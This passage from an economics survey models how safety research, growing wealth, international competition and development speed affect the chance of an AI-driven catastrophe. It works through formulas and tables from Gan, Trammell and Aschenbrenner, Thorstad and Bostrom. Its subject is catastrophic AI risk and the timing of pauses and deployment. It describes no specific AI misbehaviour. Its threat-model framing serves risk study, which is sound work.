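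Developers can also change the division in response to prices and to each other. Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical competitors, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if θ is greater than a/b. They support this by solving the game numerically for many parameter values, which is good evidence about the model but not a proof. They also find that a small compute subsidy for one developer can reduce safety. A large enough subsidy increases it, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can be very careful and still keep its lead.

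*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models more ordinary failures and gives accumulated knowledge a clearer role. It considers companies that use a language model in their business, such as a travel agency whose customer-service chatbot might give unqualified legal advice and damage the agency's reputation. The avoidable part of such losses falls as a power of the amount of safety-training data. If the exponent is 0.5, the company must quadruple its data each time it halves these losses. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, each halving of the hazard takes another eight months of ordinary research, however much the lab already knows. Tsoy deliberately excludes catastrophic risks, but if they followed a similar power law, Gan's baseline would be much too optimistic about how far large stocks of knowledge reduce risk.

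This example uses invented numbers to show how a falling safety cost can change a lab's decision. A lab releases a similar system every few months. Each release has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, or 2 percent if the lab takes special precautions. A disaster would cost the lab $100 million, so precautions save it $8 million per release in expected losses. They cost $20 million at first, but the cost falls in proportion to exp(−S) as safety knowledge grows at Gan's baseline rate.

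| Months of safety research | Cost of precautions | Expected loss avoided by the lab | Lab's choice | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.0m | $8m | No precautions | 10% |
| 6 | $11.9m | $8m | No precautions | 10% |
| 12 | $7.1m | $8m | Precautions | 2% |
| 24 | $2.5m | $8m | Precautions | 2% |

The cost falls smoothly, but the risk stays the same for almost 11 months and then drops all at once. Until then, an observer who looked only at the lab's behaviour might conclude that the research had achieved nothing. If a disaster would cost society $1 billion, the precautions would avoid $80 million in expected losses and would have been worth buying from the start. The lab eventually makes the right decision because safety becomes cheaper, even though it still ignores most of the harm it might cause.

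The two channels can also work against each other. Suppose the same research makes the system itself less dangerous, so that the chance of disaster falls in proportion to exp(−S) with or without precautions. After a year, precautions cost $7.1 million but save the lab only $2.8 million. The cost and benefit of precautions shrink together, so the lab never buys them. Risk still falls to 3.6 percent after a year, but precautions would lower it to 0.7 percent. A lab might also respond to safer systems by developing faster, as the labs in Gan's race do.

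### A new architecture

A switch to a new architecture, or basic design for AI models, is a hard case for all these formulas if the old safety methods do not work on the new design. In Gan's version with knowledge loss, old knowledge loses value only as capability rises, so a switch between two equally capable designs would cause no loss. Representing the switch requires resetting S to zero by hand. At the end of the full-speed takeoff, this raises the hazard from 1.20 to 5.6 a month. If half of the knowledge carries over, the hazard is 2.6 a month.

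In Aschenbrenner's function with β at 0.3, losing 90 percent of safety output only doubles the hazard, but losing all of it makes the hazard infinite. The formula is therefore more plausible for gradual changes across a whole economy than for the sudden failure of one field's methods.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model the threshold never falls, so representing a switch to a new design again requires changing the model by hand. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, if a firm exactly at the threshold switches to a design whose threshold is two units lower, the hazard jumps from zero to 22 percent a year. If the firm then pauses while the threshold rises by 0.25 units a year, safety takes eight years to catch up, and the chance of a catastrophe in that time is 62 percent.

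A sensible firm would go back to the old architecture, where its safety knowledge still applies. Neither Gan's model nor Fudenberg and Koh's allows this, because capability in both can stay constant but cannot fall. Both models also use a single measure of safety for all systems, whereas a lab may know a lot about one design and little about another.

The example with the falling safety cost can include this choice. After two years of research, precautions on the old architecture cost $2.5 million and leave the lab with an expected loss of $2 million. On the new architecture, precautions cost $20 million again, so the lab would skip them and accept an expected loss of $10 million. It therefore stays with the old architecture unless the new one earns at least $5.5 million more. Its accumulated knowledge gives it a reason not to switch, but the reason is too weak from society's standpoint.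 Society would bear the full $1 billion cost of a disaster, so switching without precautions is worthwhile for it only if the gain exceeds about $77 million.

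## Why richer societies may buy more safety: the existential-risk Kuznets curve

Under Aschenbrenner's hazard function, growth could doom a society that always gave the same share of its effort to safety. But people may choose to spend a larger share on safety as they get richer. Economists first used this idea to explain pollution. *Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey 1998) presents a simple model in which pollution rises with income per person and later falls. A poor society accepts dirty factories because it badly needs what they produce, but as it gets richer it gains less from extra goods and pays for cleaner production. Economists call this hump the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar shape for income inequality. On an existential-risk Kuznets curve, the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe rises and then falls in the same way.

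Even if pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow, wealth may not be the cause. Brock and Taylor's *The Green Solow Model* lists several competing explanations, including a shift from industry to services and pollution control that gets cheaper as societies do more of it. Cheaper pollution control would be closer to the accumulation of safety knowledge than to a wealth effect. The paper also reports that US data from 1950 to 2001 strongly contradict the prediction of Stokey's model that pollution per dollar of output starts to fall only when total pollution does.

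### From pollution to survival

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2011) asks what happens when new technologies can kill people as well as enrich them. In a "Russian roulette" version of the model, almost every new idea raises consumption, but each carries a tiny chance of massive loss of life. Under many standard assumptions about what people value, society should eventually put safety ahead of growth, and in some cases stop growing altogether. In a fuller version, researchers can also invent life-saving technologies, and the best policy moves research towards them. Jones (2013) estimates in the NBER Reporter that this could make consumption grow 20 to 60 percent more slowly than it otherwise could.

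The same summary cites evidence that such a shift is under way. Medical equipment and drugs accounted for 4 percent of patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. This fits the idea that richer people buy more safety, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers that everyone shares, because a patient who buys a drug gets most of the benefit.

An example shows the arithmetic behind Jones's result. Let C be consumption, measured in multiples of the level at which life is barely worth living. If γ, the curvature of utility, is 1.5, a year of life is worth 2 × (√C − 1) times what a person consumes in that year. That is four times a year's consumption at C = 9 and ten times at C = 36. Quadrupling consumption from 9 to 36 therefore raises the amount people would pay for a year of life tenfold.

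Aschenbrenner's 2019 paper applied this reasoning to the survival of humanity as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out that in Jones's richer model, growth competes with safety for researchers but is not harmful in itself, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model a larger economy can be more dangerous.

The argument for the curve depends on four premises. As people get richer, extra consumption must become less valuable to them, and survival must become more valuable. Spending on safety must reduce the danger by enough to justify its cost. Finally, the spending decisions must be made by what economists call a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who weighs all the costs and benefits correctly.

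### The turning point

In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner reduce the argument to a choice between consumption and safety. Technology, A, grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that society could consume. The planner chooses a fraction x, between 0 and 1, that society actually consumes, and gives up the rest for safety. The sacrifice might take the form of a ban on a risky production method or spending on pandemic detection. Consumption and the hazard rate are then

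C = A × x

δ = δ₀ × A^a × x^b

The exponent a (α in the original) measures how much more dangerous the world gets as technology advances. The exponent b (β in the original) measures how much the hazard falls when society gives up consumption for safety. If b is 2, giving up 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard by about 2 percent. The model requires b to be larger than both a and 1. Because b is larger than a, a society that kept its consumption constant and spent all new output on safety would become safer over time.

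Suppose society is consuming everything it can, and the planner considers giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year. The cost is 1 percent of a year's consumption. The benefit is a b percent cut in the hazard, multiplied by what a catastrophe would destroy. Let V be the value of the whole future, after allowing for risk and discounting, measured in years of current consumption. The sacrifice is worth making once

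b × δ × V > 1

Both δ and V are small at first. Technology then raises the hazard, and wealth raises the value of the future, until the product reaches 1. In terms of technology, this happens when

A^(a+γ−1) × v = 1/(b × δ₀)

where v is the value of the future in units of utility. As long as a + γ is above 1, the left side keeps rising, so there is only one turning point. Before it, the planner makes no sacrifices and the hazard grows at rate a × g. After it, the planner gives up just enough consumption to keep b × δ × V equal to 1, so the hazard falls as V rises.

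Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this path with γ = 1.5, a = 1, b = 2, and growth and discount rates of 2 percent a year. They set time zero at 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and choose δ₀ so that the present hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The table follows from their equations.

| | Present | Turning point, 25 years later | A century after the turning point |
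|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard per year | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.11% |
| Hazard if society made no sacrifices | 0.11% | 0.18% | 1.3% |
| Potential consumption given up | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Consumption, relative to the present | 1 | 1.6 | 3.5 |

At the turning point, the future is worth about 280 years of consumption, even after discounting, because people value a year of life at several times what they consume in it. Giving up 1 percent of consumption for a year then cuts the hazard by 0.0036 percentage points, which is worth 1 percent of a year's consumption, exactly the amount given up. In the model's present, the benefit of the same sacrifice would be worth less than half the consumption given up.

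In the long run, the hazard falls at the rate

(b − a) × (γ − 1)/(b + γ − 1) × g

With the simulation's values, the hazard falls by (1 × 0.5/2.5) × 2 percent, or 0.4 percent, a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe from now on is about 65 percent.

The simulated society makes no sacrifices for safety until the hazard peaks. Stokey's model has the same timing, which pollution data contradict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this feature is unappealing. If the first few safety measures were extremely effective, the planner would adopt them earlier, and safety spending would rise for a while alongside the hazard. The long-run rate of decline would stay the same.

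The version dated 23 December 2025 keeps the curve but changes the main question. A year earlier, the paper argued that faster technological progress usually lowers total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now look for the growth rate that minimises risk, and conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, this rate can have an upper limit if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation. The new abstract also distinguishes the wealth effect from another way progress lowers risk, which is by producing technological solutions.

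### Why survival requires γ above 1

After the turning point, the hazard equals 1/(b × V), where V is the value of the future measured in years of current consumption. Survival therefore depends on whether V keeps growing fast enough. The simulation runs in the table differ only in γ.

| γ | Value of the future, in years of consumption | Long-run hazard | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
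| 1.5 | Grows exponentially | Falls by 0.4% a year | About 65% |
| 1 | Grows in proportion to time | Falls in proportion to 1/time | 0% |
| 0.5 | Settles at 100 years | Settles at 0.5% a year | 0% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. A society near that limit gains almost nothing from consuming more, so the planner keeps buying more safety and the cumulative hazard stays finite.

When γ is below 1, the value of the future grows at the same rate as the value of each percentage point of consumption that the planner would have to give up to protect it. The planner therefore chooses a constant hazard, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

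When γ = 1, the hazard falls toward zero, but too slowly to prevent an eventual catastrophe. In the simulation, it approaches 1 divided by the number of years elapsed, so each doubling of the elapsed time carries a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. The period from year 1,000 to year 2,000 is therefore as dangerous as the period from year 2,000 to year 4,000.

Aschenbrenner reports that most estimates of γ, including those from asset prices and labour supply, are above 1. That supports the argument, but these estimates come from ordinary choices about money and work, and the model applies them to decisions about extinction in societies many times richer than any that has existed. The exact value also matters, because if γ were 1.1, the hazard would fall by only 0.1 percent a year in the long run.

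### Wealth and accumulated knowledge

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard falls on the far side of this curve because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. Safety is a flow that society must buy again in every period. The model has no stock of safety knowledge, so the decline does not come from decades of accumulated research. If the simulated society stopped spending on safety a century after the turning point, the hazard would immediately jump from 0.11 percent to 1.3 percent a year.

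Aschenbrenner's 2019 model includes both a wealth effect and a stock of safety knowledge. A planner divides people among producing consumption goods, producing safety goods, finding ideas for consumption, and finding ideas for safety. In the simulation, growing wealth first moves workers into safety production. Scientists move into safety research only later, and safety knowledge then grows faster. Wealth therefore starts the shift towards safety, and accumulated knowledge contributes more as the shift continues.

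The results under the planner's best allocation depend on γ and on the scale effect, which is how strongly consumption raises the hazard (ε) relative to how strongly safety output lowers it (β).

| | γ at or below 1 | γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ε below β | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible |
| ε moderately above β | Hazard settles at a constant; catastrophe certain | Hazard falls to zero; survival possible |
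| ε far above β | Catastrophe certain | Catastrophe certain |

The planner makes the greatest difference when ε is moderately above β and γ is above 1. With fixed shares of effort, the hazard would grow without limit, but the planner moves people out of producing consumption goods fast enough to overcome the scale effect at any positive discount rate. Consumption per person still grows, but more slowly than it could.

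In the bottom row, even moving nearly everyone into safety is not enough. Aschenbrenner shows that this happens when

(ε − β)/β > αλ/(1 − φ)

The right side measures how much a growing population of scientists can raise safety output per worker. The faster new ideas get harder to find, the smaller it is. Stopping population growth would not help, because in this model safety technology would also stop growing and the hazard would stay high. Cutting consumption year after year could hold the hazard down, but life would eventually become worse than death.

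Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2 for the right side, based on the whole economy. Catastrophe is unavoidable if ε is more than three times β when the right side is 2, or more than 1.5 times β when it is 0.5. The rough estimates of φ from research productivity give a wider range. With α and λ at 1, the limit is six times β using the chip figure for φ (0.8) and about 1.37 times β using the economy-wide figure (−1.7). Aschenbrenner's simulation uses an ε of 0.4 and a β of 0.3, a ratio of 1.33, which is just below the lower of these two limits. Even if a society is very willing to pay for safety, the growth of safety knowledge can still determine whether its spending is enough.

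That simulation also starts from a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year today, with γ at 1.5, but it gives only a 19.3 percent chance of surviving forever. The hazard keeps rising for centuries before it starts to fall. If population and potential output per person both grew by 1 percent a year, the hazard would fall by only 0.11 percent a year in the long run under Aschenbrenner's formulas. The gap between 19 and 65 percent comes from different assumptions about growth and the hazard, not from new evidence.

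### Does money buy safety?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) discusses the curve as part of a wider argument about the value of preventing extinction. Many people who think preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important also think existential risk is very high, perhaps 20 percent a century. But if the risk stayed that high, humanity could expect only about four more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would save only a short future. The case for prevention therefore depends on a "time of perils", a dangerous period that ends soon and gives way to very low risk. Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's curve is probably the best argument for such a period, but doubts that it succeeds.

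One of Thorstad's objections is that Aschenbrenner wrongly treats consumption as the source of existential risk. Consumption does drive climate change, since burning more fuel makes it worse. But the people most worried about extinction worry more about rogue AI and engineered diseases, which come from advances in technology. A result about consumption may not apply to those risks, especially since technology also contributes to safety.

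Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their later model is robust to the criticism of the earlier draft. They have a good case, because in the later model technology itself raises the hazard, and society can still lower it by restricting how it uses the technology. They also examine a version with transition risk, in which the hazard still rises and then falls if technology keeps growing at a constant rate and sacrifices remain effective enough.

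Thorstad's other technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that extra workers may be unable to reduce a danger with existing methods, and new safety methods may be dangerous themselves. For example, nobody could stop a large asteroid today by hiring more people. A system for deflecting asteroids might work, but others could use it to send an asteroid towards Earth, so some of the people most concerned about extinction oppose developing it.

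The later model excludes this possibility by assuming that b is larger than a. If b were no larger than a, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption shrank towards zero. Even lowering b from 2 to 1.2 would slow the hazard's eventual decline in the simulation from 0.4 percent a year to 0.12 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the assumption to show that survival is possible under good policy. It serves that purpose, but it doesn't establish that money will in fact buy enough safety.

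The slow decline in risk weakens the time-of-perils argument less than Thorstad's calculation might suggest. Thorstad calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent a century. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three centuries of life. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard takes about 18 centuries after its peak to fall to 0.01 percent a century. But Thorstad's calculation keeps the risk at 20 percent a century until the period ends, which leaves about a 1 percent chance of surviving 20 centuries. In the simulation the hazard falls throughout, so humanity survives in most possible futures.

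### Countries instead of a planner

Good policy is the weakest of the four premises. Protection from extinction is a global public good, so each country benefits from what others spend on it even if it spends nothing itself. Thorstad adds that short election cycles and cognitive biases lead governments to neglect the distant future. Climate policy is the closest real example, and Thorstad notes a wide consensus that the wealth effect will not work fast enough there to prevent irresponsible levels of harm.

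Suppose we change the simulation so that the world consists of n identical countries, each of which chooses its own sacrifices. A country bears the full loss from its sacrifices but counts only the benefit to its own citizens, so the condition for starting to make sacrifices becomes b × δ × V > n.

| Number of countries | Sacrifices begin | Peak hazard per year | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|---|
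| 1 (the planner) | in 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | in about 50 years | 0.28% | about 49% |
| 20 | in about 135 years | 1.6% | about 2% |

The curve turns down in every row, because each country eventually gets rich enough to act alone, but it turns too late to save most of the possible futures. The calculation is also fairly optimistic, because it assumes that countries merely fail to buy enough safety. Real rivals may spend some of their new wealth on dangerous technology because they fear falling behind each other. In Currie (2026), *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft that models competing agents directly, the agents eventually stop racing once they are rich enough, provided that racing raises consumption, but the outcome is often still inefficient.

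Aschenbrenner accepts that the real world probably does not allocate resources to safety optimally, but gives two reasons to study the optimum anyway. Institutions may come to aim for it over centuries. The optimum also shows the best that even perfect institutions could do for a public that cares more about the present than the future. These are good reasons to study the curve, but they give little reason to expect actual governments to follow it.

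### A transition of months or years

Aschenbrenner writes that the curve plays out over hundreds or even thousands of years, so someone looking at a few centuries around the present would probably see only rising risk. Gan's AI takeoff lasts only 18 months at full speed, and at 2 percent growth people would be 3 percent richer by its end. In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, this would raise the value of a year of life from 4.0 to 4.1 times annual consumption, which would change very little.

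AI might make the economy grow much faster. Potential consumption would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to reach the simulated turning point within 18 months. Governments would also have to notice that their citizens' priorities had changed, and act on it, within the same period.

People might also value safety more because they expect to be rich soon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include this effect, which can act before people become rich. But with γ at 1.5, even the certain prospect of unlimited wealth and perfect safety would raise the value of the future only from about 210 to 300 years of present consumption. At today's simulated hazard, the planner would start making sacrifices for safety only if the future were worth more than 450 years of present consumption.

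A sudden increase in danger would raise spending on safety much more than an increase in wealth would. Suppose AI briefly raised the simulated hazard to 1 percent a year without making anyone richer. The planner would immediately give up about 43 percent of consumption for as long as the danger lasted, cutting the hazard by about two thirds. In some scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner would also give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid AI extinction risks that are already very small. People in today's rich countries are therefore already wealthy enough to justify large sacrifices during a dangerous AI transition, if they believe in the danger and can act together.

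The same calculation assumes that sacrifices work at once. Banning a dangerous system might work at once, but safety research takes time. In Gan's model, even a lab that gave safety research all of its compute would learn less than three times as fast. A society that became willing to give up almost anything for safety halfway through an 18-month transition would still depend heavily on what safety researchers had learned before the transition began.

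## Whether slowing down gives safety knowledge time to catch up

If developers took longer to build a dangerous AI system, safety researchers would know more by the time it arrived. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) similarly argues that expanding a risky technology slowly gives governments time to write laws and build institutions, and gives scientists time to develop safeguards such as vaccines.

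A slower transition also prolongs existing dangers. A world that froze its technology today would keep its nuclear weapons and ability to engineer viruses, and would never get the better vaccines and early-warning systems that further progress might bring. Models give different results on whether this harm outweighs the benefit of giving safety knowledge time to catch up, mainly because they are built on different assumptions about what that knowledge depends on.

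### Passing through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the case for speed by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of years. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A, and technology passes through each level once. The faster it moves, the less time society spends at each level:

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster progress makes dA/dt larger, so each level adds less to the cumulative hazard, H.

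For example, suppose a technology carries a hazard of 1 percent a year at an early stage, 3 percent a year at a later stage, and nothing after that.

| Path | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Cumulative hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 10 | 10 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Twice as fast throughout | 5 | 5 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Fast start, then a slowdown | 5 | 15 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Stop at the early stage | Forever | 0 | Infinite | 0% |

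Doubling the speed halves the cumulative hazard, even though the hazard reaches 3 percent five years sooner. People living through those years would see the danger rise faster and might wrongly conclude that the acceleration had lowered their chance of survival. A burst of progress that slows at the dangerous stage does lower it. Stopping early takes 40 years to accumulate as much hazard as the original path, but catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

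The argument assumes that technology eventually leads to a safe state. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, but slowing down may still delay it. In the simulation with γ at 0.5, for instance, the hazard settles at 0.5 percent a year, so a catastrophe comes after about 200 years on average. Freezing technology at today's simulated hazard of 0.11 percent a year would raise that average to about 900 years.

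The case for speed is stronger if a planner buys more safety as society gets richer. Faster growth then brings the safer period forward, and the prospect of a better future makes survival more valuable now. The gain can be small, though. In the main simulation, jumping ten years ahead today would raise the chance of permanent survival from about 65 percent to 65.7 percent.

Permanently slow growth does much more damage. If technology grew only in proportion to t^k, where t is time, the simulated hazard would eventually fall in proportion to t^(−k/5), and survival would be possible only if k were above 5. Linear growth (k = 1) would therefore make catastrophe certain.

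### When progress itself is dangerous

Faster progress may bring more transition risk each year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ (zeta), on the speed of progress:

δ = δ₀ × A^a × (dA/dt)^ζ

If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard per year. But it also halves the time needed to cover the same ground, so the total risk stays the same. In general, the cumulative hazard is

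H = ∫ δ₀ × A^a × (dA/dt)^(ζ−1) dA

Faster progress lowers the total when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. The increase may occur because many experiments at once overwhelm the people who check them. Jones's "Russian roulette" model and Gan's transition hazard both correspond to ζ = 1, where speed alone does not change the total.

A planner's response can change the answer. Faster progress raises the hazard, which leads the planner to give up more consumption for safety. Once such sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

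ζ < 1 + b/(γ − 1)

where b measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the hazard and γ is the curvature of utility. With the simulation's values, b = 2 and γ = 1.5, the limit is 5 instead of 1. The table shows how doubling the speed over a short stretch of technology changes the risk from that stretch.

| ζ | No policy response | Planner already making sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | Falls by 46% |
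| 1 | No change | Falls by 43% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls by 34% |

The planner gets these large reductions because one sacrifice can protect against several experiments at once. Suppose that halving the danger from an experiment requires society to halve its consumption while the experiment lasts. Two experiments in a row require two periods of sacrifice, but two simultaneous experiments require only one. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way because the same system covers every laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates the savings from shared protection.

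The higher limit on ζ also applies only after the planner starts making sacrifices, which is 25 years away in the simulation. Until then the limit is 1, so a slight acceleration today would raise total risk if ζ were above 1.

If all risk came from transitions, stopping completely would be safest, because society would never run the later experiments. If there is any state risk, stopping is no longer safest. Suppose that crossing a range of technology in T years adds 0.01 × T of state hazard and, with ζ at 2, 0.04/T of transition hazard. The total is lowest, at 0.04, if the crossing takes two years, and rises to 0.05 if it takes one year or four. According to the passage that 2PM quotes from the December 2025 version of the paper, the growth rate that minimises risk stays positive as long as any state risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that below that rate, technological development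 involves no trade-off between consumption and survival.

### Safety on its own clock

All these results assume that the tools that make society safer speed up along with everything else, or that a planner adjusts policy to keep up. AI companies could instead double the speed of capability research while safety research and legislation continued at their old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves only with the calendar:

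δ = δ₀ × A × (1 + t)^(−2)

Technology, A, raises the hazard. The last factor represents policies and safety tools that get better each year, however fast technology moves. If technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, the hazard becomes δ₀ × (1 + t)^(k−2). Adding it up from now until year T gives, for any k other than 1,

H(T) = δ₀ × [(1 + T)^(k−1) − 1] / (k − 1)

If k is below 1, the power of (1 + T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the cumulative hazard never exceeds δ₀/(1 − k). If k is above 1, both the power and the cumulative hazard grow without limit. If k is exactly 1, the cumulative hazard is δ₀ × ln(1 + T), which also grows without limit.

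The original example sets the starting hazard, δ₀, at 1. With a less extreme hazard of 10 percent a year, the chances of survival are as follows.

| Growth of technology, k | 100 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 82% | 82% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 0.2% | 0% |

Freezing technology is the safest choice in this model, whereas it makes catastrophe certain in the model where safety knowledge does not grow independently of technology. Even in the last row of the table, the hazard falls every year, but too slowly for its sum over all years to be finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

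How fast technology grows now affects how dangerous each level of technology is. Faster growth means society spends less time at each level but reaches it with much less safety knowledge. With k at 0.5, technology takes 99 years to grow tenfold, and by then the hazard is 0.01 percent a year. With k at 1.5, the same growth takes less than four years, and the hazard at that level is 4.6 percent a year.

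Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the example to show a limit of their argument. They think slowing technology lowers total risk only if policy failures are severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. That condition may be easier to meet for AI than for technology as a whole, because a takeoff could last months, while laws often take years to pass.

### The value of a month

Gan's AI takeoff combines the two effects, since safety knowledge grows with time but the models already in use are dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. If a lab gives capability research a slightly larger share of its compute, x, the cumulative hazard H changes and the length of the takeoff T falls. The value of a month is the ratio of the two changes:

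V = (dH/dx) / (−dT/dx)

At full speed V is 0.083, so one more month would lower the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to about 1.303 and the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 73 percent.

If the lab learns nothing about safety, V is negative, because delay adds state hazard and leaves the transition hazard unchanged.

V can also be negative when the lab is learning. Suppose all the hazard is state hazard, every model is equally dangerous, and safety knowledge grows at a constant yield σ. Then

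H = ∫₀ᵀ δ₀ × e^(−σt) dt

V = −δ₀ × e^(−σT)

Safety knowledge depends only on the date, so extending the takeoff by a month adds a month of risk at the end without making the earlier months safer. With a hazard of 5 percent a month before any learning, Gan's yield of 0.086 and an 18-month takeoff, the extra month adds about 0.011 to the cumulative hazard.

Delay helps only if it postpones something worse than the present, such as a much stronger model or a risky training run. In Gan's scenario, delay can postpone much of the danger, because three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months.

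The same reasoning shows when a pause is worthwhile. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan calculates the net benefit of a short pause, per month, as

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of standing still

At the start of the takeoff, the benefit of a pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. Slowing the whole takeoff by a month achieves less than a pause, mainly because the lab spends part of the extra time with more dangerous models. The benefit of a pause shrinks as the takeoff proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. It stays positive until month 16.7 if the lab moves the capability share of its compute into safety research, but only until month 14.8 if all compute goes to customers. A government that waited for alarming capabilities before ordering a pause might therefore act too late, unless it could also withdraw the dangerous model from use.

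More productive safety research does not always make an extra month more valuable. Suppose a lab will launch a system after 12 months, with a hazard of 2 if there were no safety knowledge. If we ignore other dangers and safety research has productivity σ, the hazard at launch is 2 × e^(−12σ), and waiting longer reduces it at a rate of 2σ × e^(−12σ) a month.

| Safety yield per month, σ | Hazard at launch | Value of another month |
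|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.031 |
| 0.083 | 0.74 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

Another month is worth most at an intermediate yield, because at a low yield the lab learns little in that month, and at a high yield it learns a lot but earlier research has already removed nearly all the danger. In this example the value peaks when the yield σ is 1/12, and the peak comes at a lower yield if the lab has already waited longer. Gan's full model behaves similarly. Raising the yield by 10 percent lowers the value of another month by 2 percent in the 18-month takeoff, but by 33 percent in a takeoff that already lasts 69 months.

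### The best time to deploy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats the problem as choosing when to launch a superintelligent system. It also summarizes an earlier, simpler model by Binder (2021), in which humanity faces a constant background hazard until the launch, which either ends that hazard or causes extinction. In Binder's model, humanity maximizes its chance of survival by waiting until the proportional growth rate of the chance of a successful launch no longer exceeds the background hazard rate.

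Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year. When the launch risk is 20 percent, another year of research raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent. That proportional gain of 2.5 percent far exceeds the 0.1 percent background hazard, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. It remains so until the launch risk falls to about 0.9 percent.

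Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who lose much more by waiting. In the basic model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, a death rate of 2.5 percent a year. A successful launch raises their life expectancy to 1,400 years by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If the only alternative were never to launch, launching at once would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent.

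The table applies both approaches to a system with an initial launch risk of 50 percent, assuming that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year.

| Launch risk removed each year | Best delay for humanity's survival, with a 0.1% background hazard | Best delay for the life expectancy of existing people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 years | None |
| 10% | 38 years | 9 years |
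| 50% | 8 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 3 years | Less than 2 years |

Bostrom observes that both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an earlier launch, because slow progress makes waiting nearly useless and fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. Gan's value of a month rises and falls in the same way.

The large gap between the columns comes from different values, not from a disagreement about AI safety. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that the paper does not address how to minimise existential risk, so its short delays are a poor guide for anyone who cares mainly about future generations.

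Bostrom also considers safety progress that changes speed. He expects a burst of progress once the system exists, because researchers can then experiment on it, rather than only on its weaker predecessors, and perhaps use it as an assistant. The burst would last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. In many of the paper's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, they should adjust the launch date as results come in, launching sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad, rather than fix the date in advance.

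This plan conflicts with Gan's finding that late pauses backfire, because the two models differ on how dangerous a finished system is before launch. In Bostrom's basic model it poses no danger until then, so the only harm from a pause is the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month at the end of the full-speed takeoff, so the chance of catastrophe in the first month of waiting could be more than 40 percent. Pausing after the system is finished makes sense only if the lab can contain it.

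### Time, effort or capability

The arguments for speed and for delay rest on different assumptions about how much people will know about safety when a given capability arrives. An example shows how much this difference matters. A lab is working on an AI advance that carries a transition hazard of 0.4, and the existing system adds a hazard of 0.05 a year until the advance is complete. If the advance takes one year, safety knowledge halves the transition hazard to 0.2 by completion. The lab is considering taking two years instead.

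| What safety knowledge depends on | Chance of catastrophe: one year | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 22% | 18% |
| Effort, with the same budget every year | 22% | 18% |
| Effort, with the same total budget | 22% | 26% |
| Capability reached | 22% | 26% |

If knowledge grows with time, delay halves the transition hazard again. If it grows with effort, delay helps only if someone keeps funding the research. If the same budget is spread over two years, the lab learns nothing extra and is exposed to the existing system for longer. If knowledge depends only on the capability reached, the lab knows the same amount at either speed, so the case for moving faster is correct.

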